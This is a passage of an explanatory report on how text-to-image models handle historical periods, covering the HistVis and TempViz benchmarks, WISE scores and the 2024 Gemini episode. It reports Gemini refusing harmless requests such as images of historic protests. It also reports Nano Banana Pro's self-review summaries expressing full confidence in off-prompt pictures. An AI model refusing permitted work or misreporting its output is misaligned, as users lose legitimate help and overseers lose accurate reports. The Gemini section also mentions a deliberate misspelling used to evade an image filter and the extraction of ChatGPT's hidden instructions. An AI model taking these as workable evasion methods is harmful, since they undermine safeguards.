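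The classifier adds some uncertainty. In the first version, it recognised only 82% of real engravings in testing but labelled 95% of SDXL's 17th-century pictures as engravings. Either SDXL's engravings are more typical of the style than real ones, or the classifier also mistook some other pictures for engravings. For the published version, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić recalculated the scores many times, randomly reassigning labels at the classifier's error rate. Most dominant styles still ranked clearly first, but FLUX.1's for the 1950s and SDXL's for the 1970s and for the 20th century as a whole did not.

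### Asking for photorealism

The last column of the table shows what happened when De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tried to override the defaults through the prompt. They changed the wording to "A photorealistic image of [activity] in the [historical period]" and added the negative prompt "black and white image". A negative prompt names something to avoid. The software usually replaces the noise estimate made without a prompt in the guidance formula with one made from the negative prompt, so that each step moves the picture away from what the negative prompt describes.

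Asking SDXL for photorealism mostly failed. Engraving still dominated its pictures of the 17th, 18th and 19th centuries, though with scores about ten points lower. In the 1910s, 1930s and 1950s, monochrome photography lost its lead to paintings and illustrations. The request made pictures of the 1970s less photographic. Colour photography had been the most common style for that decade, at 35%, but after the request 72% of the pictures were illustrations.

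De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić conclude that SDXL's historical associations are deep-rooted. But illustrations also rose from 85% to 92% for the 21st century, which can serve as a control. Associations with the past can't explain that rise, which suggests there is also another cause. The word "photorealistic" may be responsible. It usually describes paintings and computer renderings that look like photographs, and SDXL may have learned to associate it with them from captions. The negative prompt may have made things worse, because nearly all surviving photographs of the 1930s are black and white, so steering SDXL away from black and white also steers it away from photography. Alternatively, the classifier, which learned what a photograph looks like from an art collection, may have mistaken SDXL's glossier pictures for illustrations.

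A more natural request would have been "A colour photograph of". The experiment is therefore good evidence that one plausible fix failed on one model from 2023, but only weak evidence that prompts in general can't change a default style.

### How the software looks for anachronisms

The search for objects from the wrong period starts with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. It receives only the prompt and lists things that might wrongly appear in the image, with a yes-or-no question for each. For a person listening to music in the 19th century, the sample list contains modern music devices, clothing and surroundings. Of the four language models that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared, GPT-4o proposed the most items per prompt, 8.9 on average, and had the fewest duplicates.

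Three vision-language models (GPT-4o again, LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL) then check the image for the proposed items. Each model answers every question about the image, and the majority answer is accepted. A program also merges different names for the same object, so that "cell phone" and "smartphone" count once. An image with at least one confirmed item counts as anachronistic.

All three models detected the smartphone in a 19th-century scene, but they agreed less about clothing and rooms. In a picture of a person exercising in the 18th century, GPT-4o and LLaMA reported modern clothing and Qwen did not. All three detected the modern frying pan in an 18th-century kitchen, but Qwen did not flag the rest of the kitchen.

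This method can only detect errors covered by GPT-4o's questions. The sample questions concern present-day things, so a Victorian dress in a 17th-century scene would probably go undetected. Asking several questions per image also raises the risk of false alarms. If the software wrongly answered "yes" to 2% of questions, asking nine per image would flag about 16% of flawless pictures. The share of SDXL images flagged stayed below 5% for the centuries before the 20th, so false alarms must be rarer than that, at least for engravings.

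*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a general test of image models, covers this subject with a single question about whether an image accurately reflects the "iconic elements" of a historical period, such as its technology, clothing and architecture. This question rewards images for including typical things, so a scene with period costumes and a laptop might still score well. HistVis would detect the laptop if GPT-4o had listed laptops as a possible anachronism.

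### Frequency and severity

SD3 had the most anachronisms. The software flagged 15% of its images for the 17th and 18th centuries, 20% for the 19th and 17% for the 20th. By decade, the rate peaked at 25% for the 1930s and fell to 10% for the 1990s. FLUX.1 stayed at 12% to 13% across the centuries, and SDXL, the oldest of the three, had by far the fewest. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić left out the 21st century, where modern objects would not be anachronisms.

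For individual objects they defined two measures:

$$\text{Frequency} = \frac{n_{\text{detected}}}{N} \qquad \text{Severity} = \frac{n_{\text{detected}}}{n_{\text{proposed}}}$$

The first is the share of a model's images for a period in which the software found the object. The second is the share of cases in which the software found the object after GPT-4o had proposed it. The name "severity" is misleading because it doesn't measure how glaring the error is. A smartphone in one picture out of ten gets a lower severity than a slightly wrong bottle in nine out of ten.

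Ironing in the 17th century is a convenient example because only one of the 100 activities involves it. SD3 generated ten images of it, and the software found modern ironing equipment in all ten, so the severity is 10/10, or 1.0. By the definition, the frequency should be 10 out of the 1,000 images that SD3 made for the 17th century, or 1%, but the paper lists 0.25%.

The listed figure fits a denominator of 4,000, the number of images that SD3 made for all four centuries together. The listed frequencies for SD3's 17th-century objects also fit it. They add up to 3.4%, which is 136 detections out of 4,000 images and roughly matches the overall rate of 15% of 1,000 images. Out of 1,000 images, 3.4% would be only 34 detections. Multiplying the frequencies of single objects by four therefore corrects them, while the overall rates need no correction. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić define the severity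 denominator as the number of prompts for which GPT-4o proposed the object, but they must have counted images, because dividing by the one ironing prompt would give a severity of 10.

Modern clothing accounts for most of the rise in detections between SD3's 17th-century and 19th-century pictures. The software found it in 29 of the 17th-century pictures and 89 of the 19th-century ones, an increase of 60, while detections of all the listed objects rose by 71, from 136 to 207. The vision-language models also disagree more about clothing than about any other kind of anachronism. The software may have made more mistakes with the 19th-century pictures, because a suit from that period looks more like a modern one than a doublet does. Or SD3 may really have drawn more modern clothes, perhaps in the pictures that looked like colour photographs. The totals don't show how much each contributed.

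SDXL has a low rate of anachronisms, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić credit it with the highest historical accuracy. But SDXL also turns the early centuries into engravings, and engravings of the 17th century usually show 17th-century clothes and tools. This strong default style might keep modern objects out, or it might just make them harder to see. In either case, a prompt that removed the engraving look could raise the anachronism count. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić classified the style of their photorealistic pictures but did not search them for anachronisms.

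### Why people in the 18th century wear headphones

The software found modern audio devices in seven of the ten pictures that SD3 made of a person listening to music in the 18th century. SDXL did at least as badly on this prompt, although its overall record was good. According to De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, such errors occur because the idea of listening to music influences the images more than the period does.

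The captions of training pictures make this plausible. Before sound recording, people had to be near a musician to hear music, and a painter would probably have called the scene a concert or a lesson. Pictures captioned "listening to music" are mostly recent, and headphones are the easiest way to show in a still image that a lone person is hearing something. The words "18th century" are associated with wigs and candlelight. Since few training pictures match both parts of the prompt, the model combines elements associated with each. Similarly, associations with the word "migrant" may have outweighed those with the title "Migrant Mother".

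The activity does not override the stated period in every prompt. For "A person navigating using a device", the software found no modern navigation device in SD3's ten 17th-century pictures and only one in its ten 19th-century pictures. Artists have long depicted navigation with compasses, charts and sextants, but solitary listening has no similar pictorial tradition. The software flagged all ten 20th-century pictures as anachronistic, though this result is less reliable because satellite navigation was already on sale in the 1990s.

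FLUX.1's pictures for the 17th and 18th centuries contain no audio devices, so the prompt does not always lead to headphones. Ten pictures per model are too few to show how large the difference between models is.

Some of the 100 activities are also less timeless than De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić intended. In "A person closing a register after a sale", "register" could refer to a ledger, but in most captions the word probably means a cash register, which was invented in 1879. If a model puts one in a 17th-century shop, it is reproducing an anachronism already in the prompt.

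### How often people agreed with the software

To test the software, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić showed crowd workers 1,800 of SD3's images, 200 for each period except the 21st century, and asked whether each contained an anachronism. Three people judged each image. After removing workers who failed control questions, they had all three answers for 680 images, from 234 people. The majority answer of the three vision-language models matched the majority answer of the people on 75% of the images. GPT-4o alone matched it on 72%, LLaMA on 68% and Qwen on 63%.

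The human raters agreed with one another at a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.63, which makes their majority vote a reasonable yardstick. The 75% is not corrected for chance, and it should be, because anachronisms are a minority of cases. If people found them in 20% of the images, a program that always answered "no" would agree with them 80% of the time.

Suppose the software flagged 18% of the sample, close to SD3's usual rate. Agreement of 75% could then reflect very different results. If people flagged 20% of the images, only about a third of the software's flags were correct. If people flagged 43%, all of its flags were correct, but it missed more than half of the anachronisms. SD3's true rate could be well below the published figures or more than twice as high. *AnachroBench* avoids this problem by inserting modern objects into real photographs, so the correct answer is known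 in advance.

The published rates of 20% and 25% seem to come from GPT-4o alone, so the 72% figure is the one that applies to them. Both rates already appear in the first version of the paper, in which GPT-4o did all the detection, and the 17th-century figures for individual objects are identical in both versions. A vote among three models would almost certainly have changed some of these figures. The ranking of the three image generators is probably more reliable than the rates because the same software judged all three, although people checked only SD3's pictures.

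### Estimating who should be in the picture

The last part of HistVis concerns the sex and race of the people shown. FairFace, a program that classifies faces, assigned each face a sex and one of seven racial categories, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić discarded classifications with a confidence below 0.7. In a sample of 5,000 images, another program, DeepFace, gave the same classification as FairFace for sex in 95.9% of cases and for race in 90.8%. Both programs can still make the same mistake, and both were trained on photographs, while many of these faces are painted or engraved.

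The plain counts are striking. SDXL's pictures of the 17th century showed 930 men and 70 women. SD3's pictures of the 1950s leaned the other way, with 700 women and 300 men. To say whether such proportions are wrong, one needs to know who did these things at the time, and nobody has records of who sang, cooked or waited for a ride across the whole world in 1650. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked GPT-4o to estimate the shares for each activity and period, and then measured the gap:

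$$\text{Over}_d = \max(0,\; P_d - \hat{P}_d) \qquad \text{Under}_d = \max(0,\; \hat{P}_d - P_d)$$

$P_d$ is the share of group $d$ in the pictures, and $\hat{P}_d$ is GPT-4o's estimate of that share. If GPT-4o estimates that 60% of cooks are women and the pictures show 40%, women are under-represented by 20 points and men are over-represented by 20.

FLUX.1 over-represented white people in all 20 categories of activity, by between 19 percentage points (urban life) and 68 points (art). Since the pictures cannot be more than 100% white, GPT-4o's baseline estimate for the share of white people among those making or admiring art must have been at most 32%.

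That makes sense for the world as a whole, and GPT-4o's instructions were to consider global history and not to focus on one region. But the image models received no such instruction. A white woman sketching in 17th-century Delft is a correct image for "A person sketching something in the 17th century". Ten such pictures in a row leave out most of humanity, which is a real bias, but the bias may lie in where the model sets its scenes. The measure can't distinguish a model that always sets its scenes in Europe and populates them accurately from one that puts white people into a Chinese market. Both would score badly, although only the second would have made an error about people.

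The results on sex depend less on geography, but De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić describe them inconsistently. They write that FLUX.1 tends to over-represent men, and name art, agriculture and craftsmanship among the clearest cases. The averages in their table show the reverse for all three, with women over-represented by 44 points in art. Women have the larger excess in 16 of the 20 categories. The table is probably right and the summary wrong, because two specific examples in the text, too many men cooking and too many women in education, match the table.

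### Testing the estimates

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked the baseline against statistics on education, agriculture and work from Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run figures on development. GPT-4o's estimates differed from the recorded shares by 4.6 percentage points on average, the smallest error of the four language models. For the shares of men and women, the difference was 1.9 points.

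For geography, though, the check used continents. Converting national statistics into racial categories would have been reductive, as De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić say, and they were right to avoid it, but they never tested the racial estimates on which the results for race depend. GPT-4o's errors were largest for the 19th century, the earliest period with enough data, at 17 points for Europe and 12.5 for Asia. They did not test its estimates for the 17th and 18th centuries.

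They also repeated the comparison for FLUX.1 with estimates from LLaMA 3.2 and got nearly the same deviations. For example, the excess of white people in agriculture was 58.5 points instead of 58. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because language models learn from overlapping text. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* points out that this text reflects patterns in what people documented, preserved and digitised. The models also don't always agree. For Europe's share in the 19th century, LLaMA was off by 28 points and Claude 3.7 by 47.

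De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call the estimates "historically plausible baselines" in the ICLR abstract, but in the paper itself they describe them as a coarse approximation that inherits the language model's biases and cannot replace expert knowledge. They argue that historical records are too sparse for a study of this scale, and that rough estimates can still reveal extreme imbalances. This is fair for the largest gaps, since even an error of 17 points would not erase an excess of 58, though it could erase most of the 19-point excess in urban life. Better estimates would not show whether FLUX.1 had the wrong people or had merely set every scene in Europe. Finding that out would require prompts that name a country.

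## Buildings, maps and artworks requested by date

If a prompt asks for the Berlin Wall on 23 October 1983, anyone can look up whether the wall was still standing. Most of the everyday scenes in HistVis can't be checked this way. *TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) uses requests that can be checked to test five text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2024.

The test has 1,985 combinations of a subject and a time, each in four wordings, such as "Create a photorealistic image of", for a total of 7,940 prompts. Two of the five categories, animals at different ages and landscapes by season or time of day, have little to do with history. Holtermann and colleagues left people out to separate questions of stereotype from questions of time, so the test doesn't cover clothing.

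### What counted as correct

For the buildings, Holtermann and colleagues took 71 demolished structures from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and gave each one four dates: long before the demolition, just before it, just after it and long after it. The building should be standing on the first two dates and gone on the last two, so a model that ignored the date and always drew it intact would be right half the time.

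The guidance for judging a demolished building lists words such as "rubble", "debris" and "ruins". Those words suit the week after a demolition, but decades later most sites hold something else. An image of rubble could therefore be marked correct for a year when the site was a car park.

The maps cover 12 regions whose borders have changed, with dates that people often type into Google after the region's name. One example is Europe in 1938.

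The artworks come from 13 Western styles. Some prompts name the style, while others give only a year when it was popular, so the model has to infer Impressionism from 1875, for example. One sample prompt is for "Ancient Art that was popular in the Western world in 1732", which makes sense only as 1732 BC. The feature list for modern art is a copy of the one for medieval art and includes "gothic" and "byzantine". The annotators also had real artworks for comparison, which probably limited the effect of these mistakes.

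Two annotators judged 500 pictures, 20 per model in each category. They checked whether each picture was free of visible defects, showed the right subject, and got the time right. They agreed perfectly on the time for buildings and maps (a kappa of 1.0) and almost perfectly for artworks (0.92). But neither was a specialist in architecture or art, and both worked from the same reference pictures, which often showed a building in only one state, so they could have made the same mistakes.

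### Sharper pictures without better dates

No model got the era right in more than 75% of its pictures in any category. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, had the best average at 46%. FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs, came second at 38% but was far ahead on image quality, with 87% of its pictures free of visible defects.

The eight-point gap is too small to show that the older model is better at dates. Each average rests on about 100 pictures, so the difference has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. The newer model produces much better pictures but was not visibly more accurate on dates. Training gives no reason to expect greater accuracy, because it scores only the model's noise estimate.

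The result is also weak evidence that CLIP, which encodes the prompt, is not the main cause of period errors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 relies on CLIP alone, while FLUX.1-dev adds the T5 text encoder, so FLUX should have done better if CLIP were the main cause. The evidence is weak because the two models differ in many other ways.

The averages include the animals and landscapes, so they overstate how well the models handle history. Holtermann and colleagues report accuracy on the time as low as 15% for maps. If each category had 100 pictures, their detailed scores for automatic judges imply that both the subject and the time were right in 23 pictures of buildings, 5 maps, and either 45 or 55 artworks, since both artwork counts fit the published scores.

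The maps had visual defects as well as wrong dates. Even FLUX produced visible defects in half of its maps, and two versions of SDXL did not produce a single coherent map. Borders must be drawn in exact places, and a model that has only learned what maps tend to look like can draw something map-like without getting any border right. Errors matter less in artworks, because a style such as Impressionism is a general look, which is what these models learn best, and a smeared face can pass for brushwork.

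### Checking dates with software

Human judges are slow, so most large studies use software to check the pictures. Holtermann and colleagues compared several software methods against the annotators' answers on the same 500 pictures.

The oldest of them, CLIPScore, measures the CLIP similarity between a picture and its prompt. Its correlation with the annotators' judgments of time period was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was no better at detecting whether the right subject was present (0.02), though it did somewhat better on artworks than on other images.

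In the second method, one model writes a caption for the picture and another measures how close that caption is to the prompt. This score tended to be slightly higher when the subject was right (a correlation of 0.16) and lower when the time was right (−0.18). A caption like "a map of Europe" is very close to the prompt "a map of Europe in 1938", whatever borders the map shows. Since nearly all the maps were wrong, their high scores alone could make the overall correlation with correct time negative. An intact building has a similar effect when the prompt asked for a date after its demolition, because the caption names the building and the missing rubble doesn't lower the score.

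This matters for any study that measures historical accuracy with CLIP, and it is one more reason not to read van Noord and Garcia's similarity scores as evidence that a picture shows the right decade. TempViz doesn't directly test their method, since they compared pictures with pictures and CLIPScore compares pictures with text. TempViz was also a hard test for CLIP, because prompts about alpacas and Poland may have different typical scores, which would hide a small effect of the date. A fairer test would give CLIP one picture and several captions that differ only in the year, and see which caption it ranks first. Holtermann and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP works better when it ranks alternatives, but they did not try this.

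They also asked three vision-language models whether each picture was correct. GPT-5, from 2025, did best, with a macro F1 of 72%. F1 combines two rates. Precision, $P$, is the share of the pictures a judge accepts that really are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of the correct pictures that it accepts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 calculates this once for the correct pictures and once for the incorrect ones, and averages the two. Random guessing scored 47.7%.

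The maps show why the average is necessary. The published scores imply that GPT-5 accepted two maps out of 100, both of them wrong, and rejected all five that were right, so it judged 93 maps correctly. Its F1 is 96% for the incorrect maps and zero for the correct ones, so the macro F1 is 48%, no better than guessing. Holtermann and colleagues note that GPT-5 made its fewest errors on maps and suggest that their dates are easier for it to check. A simpler explanation, given the counts, is that GPT-5 rejected nearly every map and nearly all of them were wrong.

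GPT-5 was nearly as strict with buildings. It rejected all 77 that were wrong but accepted only 4 of the 23 that were right. Using its judgments to measure accuracy would have given 4% instead of 23%.

GPT-5's 72% is not comparable to GPT-4o's 72% agreement with people in HistVis, because the HistVis figure is simple agreement.

### Time in the WISE benchmark

TempViz covers models only up to 2024. For later models, the closest thing to a shared benchmark is *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 prompts that describe something without naming it, so the model has to infer what to draw. Among the 167 prompts about time, a typical historical one describes the signature instrument of 1950s rock and roll. Others concern the season or the hour, such as the Pyramids of Giza at 8 p.m. Tokyo time. The time score is therefore only partly about history, since a model could score well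 by converting time zones correctly.

GPT-4o rates each picture from 0 to 2 on consistency with the prompt ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$), and the three ratings produce one score:

$$\text{WiScore} = \frac{0.7\,C + 0.2\,R + 0.1\,A}{2}$$

A beautiful and perfectly realistic picture of the wrong thing gets 0.3. This reward for looks may partly explain why FLUX.1-dev beats Stable Diffusion 1.5 on time here, by 0.58 to 0.35, when it had no advantage in TempViz. FLUX may also be better at solving the riddles, which TempViz doesn't contain.

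Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Agent*, used a version of the benchmark that people had checked, WISE-Verified, and included newer models. These are the time scores from both:

| Model | Year | WISE | WISE-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| BAGEL | 2025 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
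| BAGEL, reasoning first | 2025 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 2025 | – | 0.57 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2025 | – | 0.69 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2025 | – | 0.82 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 2026 | – | 0.65 |
| Qwen-Image-Agent | 2026 | – | 0.92 |

Scores are comparable only within the same column. Those in the second column have improved greatly since 2022, but time remains a weak spot. It was the worst of six categories for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0, and tied for worst for Google's Nano Banana Pro.

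Reasoning before drawing helped a great deal. When BAGEL, an open model, wrote out its reasoning about the prompt first, its score on WISE-Verified rose from 0.35 to 0.63, with no change to the part that draws. In Qwen-Image-Agent, a language model, GPT-5.5, lists what the prompt leaves out, fills in what it can, searches the web for the rest, and passes a detailed description to Qwen-Image-2.0. The same image model scores 0.65 without this help and 0.92 with it. Zhang and colleagues don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of searching on these prompts, and most of them probably need no search, because a language model can supply facts such as the instrument rock and roll was famous for without looking them up.

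Image models sometimes fail even when the prompt states what to draw. Niu and colleagues had GPT-4o replace each riddle with a direct description of the picture wanted. Qwen-Image's time score rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's from 0.35 to 0.50. Of the time prompts that were originally difficult, however, 62% remained difficult after the rewrite. In those cases, presumably either the models failed to draw what was described or the rewrite left out something they needed.

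### What looking it up could fix

The systems in use at the end of 2026 are newer than almost everything in the table, and nobody seems to have published a historical test of them comparable to TempViz or HistVis. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers forbidden content and dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, but includes no test of dates or periods. *Qwen-Image-Bench* ranks GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, first of 18 models with 64.7 points out of 100 on its Chinese prompts, but that score combines the question about historical periods with 55 others, such as whether hands are anatomically correct. It is therefore unclear whether the new models still make the older models' errors.

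The likely effect of reasoning and search is clearer for some subjects than for others. Artworks should benefit most, because the models in TempViz could already produce many styles when given their names, and a language model can turn "1875" into "Impressionism" without looking anything up. Rewriting the prompt could also help with Tank Man, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced a recognisable protest once van Noord and Garcia described the scene in the prompt. A system that looked up the title could write that description itself.

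A text search can establish whether a building still existed on the date in the prompt, but finding out what it looked like requires a picture. According to *Gen-Searcher* (2026), Nano Banana Pro searched only for text. Text might mention that a station had a glass roof without describing the roof's shape. Google's later Nano Banana 2 also retrieves images, but it then has to choose the right one.

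Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, measured how hard that choice can be. They wrote 500 prompts about things in the news in July 2026, such as new products and sports kits, and had search agents look for reference pictures. The best of the agents built on frontier models, which used GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference for 51.5% of the prompts. Good references raised Nano Banana Pro's score from 26.1 out of 100 without an agent to 47.6 with the GPT-6 Astra agent. The score reached 58.9 with a small model that Li and colleagues had trained to identify the subject from text first, check each candidate picture against its source, and crop out everything but the subject.

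Li and colleagues made these prompts deliberately difficult by keeping only those for which at least half of the search results showed the wrong thing. All of the prompts concern the present, whereas people have had decades to put pictures online of a building demolished in 1965. But searches for historical subjects would also return images from the wrong date, just as a search for a football club's new shirt returns last season's as well. A search for a building after its demolition will mostly return photographs of it standing.

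Maps are the hardest case. A system that searched for Europe in 1938 would find no single correct map, since Germany annexed Austria in March and the Sudetenland in October. It would have to pick a month or ask the user for one. It would then need to draw the borders accurately, and searching doesn't improve an image model's ability to draw. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agent an older image model, its overall score on their own benchmark, which isn't historical, fell from 45.4 to 28.3.

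A system also has to detect when a prompt leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues report that their agent sometimes failed when a prompt gave only a date and a place and the user meant the event that happened there. A stronger language model helped, but a better image model made no difference. They also found that searching for too many pictures makes the result worse, because it starts to resemble loosely related references. Many users don't have access to such a system. When Images 2.0 came out in April 2026, The Decoder reported that extended results with thinking were available only to paying subscribers.

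Some errors would remain even if a search found a suitable reference image. A reference for the main building doesn't cover the shop signs, lamp posts and window frames around it, so the model fills these in from what it learned in training. Photographs from the 1930s are usually black and white, so using one as a reference could even strengthen the default style. A search also can't determine the right setting for "A person cooking in the 18th century", because the prompt doesn't say where the person is.

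A final check of the picture could catch some of the remaining errors. Nano Banana Pro reviews its own output, and *Banana100* (2026) examined its summaries of those reviews while having it copy pictures repeatedly. In rare cases the model detected a mismatch with the prompt and tried again. More often its summaries expressed full confidence in the picture, even when the picture had nothing to do with the prompt. These requests were for copies, which are easier to check than a date. *AnachroBench* tests a different skill, spotting modern objects in old photographs.

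## Google Gemini and the racially diverse Nazi soldiers

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian people in German uniform when users asked for a German soldier from 1943. Image models had often drawn too many white men, and Google had tried to correct for this, but the correction also affected prompts that already determined who should be in the picture. HistVis later found the opposite error in FLUX.1, which drew too many white people.

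### From a viral post to a pause

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February. On 20 February, a user of the social network X posted images that Gemini had generated when asked for a 1943 German soldier. According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, the user misspelled "soldier" on purpose to get past a filter that would have blocked pictures of Nazis. Other users posted images of Vikings and American Founding Fathers. Quartz described a request for an "image of a pope" that produced a female pope and a Black pope.

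All of these were screenshots that people had chosen to share, and the Associated Press (2024) could not verify which prompts produced the soldiers and the Founding Fathers. *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* provides the best check, because Robertson tried several prompts for it on 21 February. Gemini refused to draw the soldier on a desktop computer, but a colleague's mobile app produced what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. A request for a US senator from the 1800s returned pictures that included Black and Native American women. No woman served in the Senate until 1922, but two Black men did in the 1870s, so the sex of these senators is a clearer mistake than their race. A request for "the Founding Fathers" returned almost only white men. How often Gemini made such errors is unknown, because Google switched the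 feature off before anyone published a systematic count.

Google apologised on X on 21 February and stopped Gemini from drawing people on 22 February, two days after the post about the soldier, according to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024). In a memo that NPR (2024) reviewed, chief executive Sundar Pichai called some of Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said the repair would take a matter of weeks, according to Kleinman's *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*.

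Six months later, in August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, using a new image model, Imagen 3, and starting with paying subscribers and in English. Gemini still would not generate photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors. Google credited technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The announcement gives no results for historical prompts and does not explain what Google had changed in its handling of diversity.

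### What Google confirmed and what others inferred

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's fullest account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Gemini generated its pictures with a model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, reasoning that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan did not mention any particular picture.

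In tests on 23 February, the Associated Press found that Gemini also would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. Google had by then paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people, which may explain some of these refusals, but the reason given in one refusal was the risk of misinformation or of trivialising sensitive topics.

Raghavan's word "tuned" could mean extra training or written instructions to the chatbot. Most outside accounts settled on instructions. In these accounts, Gemini's language model added words about ethnicity or sex to each request and passed the longer prompt to Imagen 2, which drew the image. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains the process this way but notes that Google had not confirmed the instructions. *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* (Albergotti, 2024) cites a Bloomberg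 report that also blamed hidden changes to prompts. One of Robertson's screenshots fits this explanation, because Gemini introduced its senators as "diverse", a word that was not in the request.

Fortune (2024) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the episode mostly on "not thorough testing". Poor testing may explain why nobody caught the problem before release, but not what caused it.

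OpenAI's products worked similarly. Albergotti reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions, which included using "all different descents with equal probability". When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL·E 3 in spring 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024), they could see the rewritten prompts. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but the rewrite of "rich people" didn't mention diversity. The prompt "a successful person" produced 20 pictures, each of a young white man.

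Longer prompts seemed to bypass the correction. In *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, Ferreira (2024) had ChatGPT write short scenes about people in four occupations, without demographic details, and then illustrate them with DALL·E 3. All 20 judges and all 20 pastors were white men. Such corrections apparently depend on how a prompt is worded, so they can miss the cases they were meant for and alter others that didn't need correcting.

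An error inherited from training data is harder to remove than one caused by an added instruction. Stable Diffusion never drew a white subject for "migrant", though no one had instructed it to avoid them, and a developer would have to change the data or the training to fix the association. A developer can delete an instruction to diversify in minutes, but the inherited bias then returns. Robertson recalls a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced images of only white people, nearly all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced images of people of colour.

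### The cost of an instruction to diversify

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how such an instruction affects historical images. It tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 but could not include Gemini, because Google had disabled Gemini's generation of images of people.

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o propose historical events and groups who took part in them, then work out each group's race or sex from Wikipedia. This produced 600 cases about race and 156 about sex. Two people checked 130 of the cases and found about 93% correct. For each case, the researchers used a prompt requesting the faces of representative members of the group, then repeated it with one of two additions. The first was a request for people "from diverse racial groups", and the second was a clause saying that anyone could hold the role whatever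 their race.

FairFace, the face classifier that HistVis also used, listed which of seven racial groups appeared in each picture. One of the scores counts how many groups the picture got right, whether by including them or by leaving them out:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups correctly shown} + \text{groups correctly left out}}{7}$$

If only white people took part in an event and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it is right about five groups out of seven, or 71%. These are the results for race with DALL·E 3, with the surplus converted from percentages into numbers of groups:

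| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| the same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| anyone can hold the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| the same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Either instruction lowered the score by about eight points. Stable Diffusion 2's score fell three to five points from a baseline of 63.7%. Only the prompt changed, not the image model, so the instruction must have caused the drop, which the Gemini screenshots could not establish for Gemini.

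Accuracy was strikingly low even without an instruction, with the average picture wrong about two or three of the seven groups. OpenAI's software may already have been diversifying the prompts, but that can't fully explain the errors, since Stable Diffusion 2 doesn't rewrite prompts and scored about the same. FairFace probably contributed, because misreading one face in a crowd is enough to add a whole group. The drop in accuracy after adding the instruction is more trustworthy than the baseline score, because the same classifier judged both sets of pictures.

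In the rows with facts from Wikipedia, a language model first read about who took part in the event and added this to the prompt. Accuracy rose above the original baseline. The gain is probably somewhat inflated because the same search method produced the answer key, so an error in the key could count in the method's favour.

Asking the language model only to think step by step brought accuracy on race back to roughly the baseline, but didn't reliably help with sex. Wan and colleagues found that the model could recognise that only men had taken part and then plan how to change this, because the instruction to diversify was still there. (The results for sex are less dependable in general: the paper lists identical scores for both image models under one of the instructions, probably a copying error.)

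### A soldier in 1943 and a cook in the 18th century

The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" specifies an army and a year. Historians know that nearly all the soldiers in that army were white men, so a single picture can be wrong. There were exceptions, such as the Indian Legion, which Germany recruited largely from prisoners of war. A picture of an Indian soldier could accurately show that unit, but it would mislead someone who asked for a typical soldier.

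The prompt "A person cooking in the 18th century" specifies only the activity and the century, so a woman in a kitchen in Edo, a cook on a British warship and an enslaved cook in Virginia would all be correct. A single image can't be wrong about who is cooking, but a large set of images can over-represent some groups.

It is less obvious what a balanced run would look like. It could follow the world's population at the time, or that of the user's country. Counting everyone who cooked at home would give mostly women, while counting only paid cooks might not. Ferreira likewise argues that a technology conference today has different attendees in Nairobi than in Silicon Valley, so "a technology conference" has no correct demographic profile until someone names the place.

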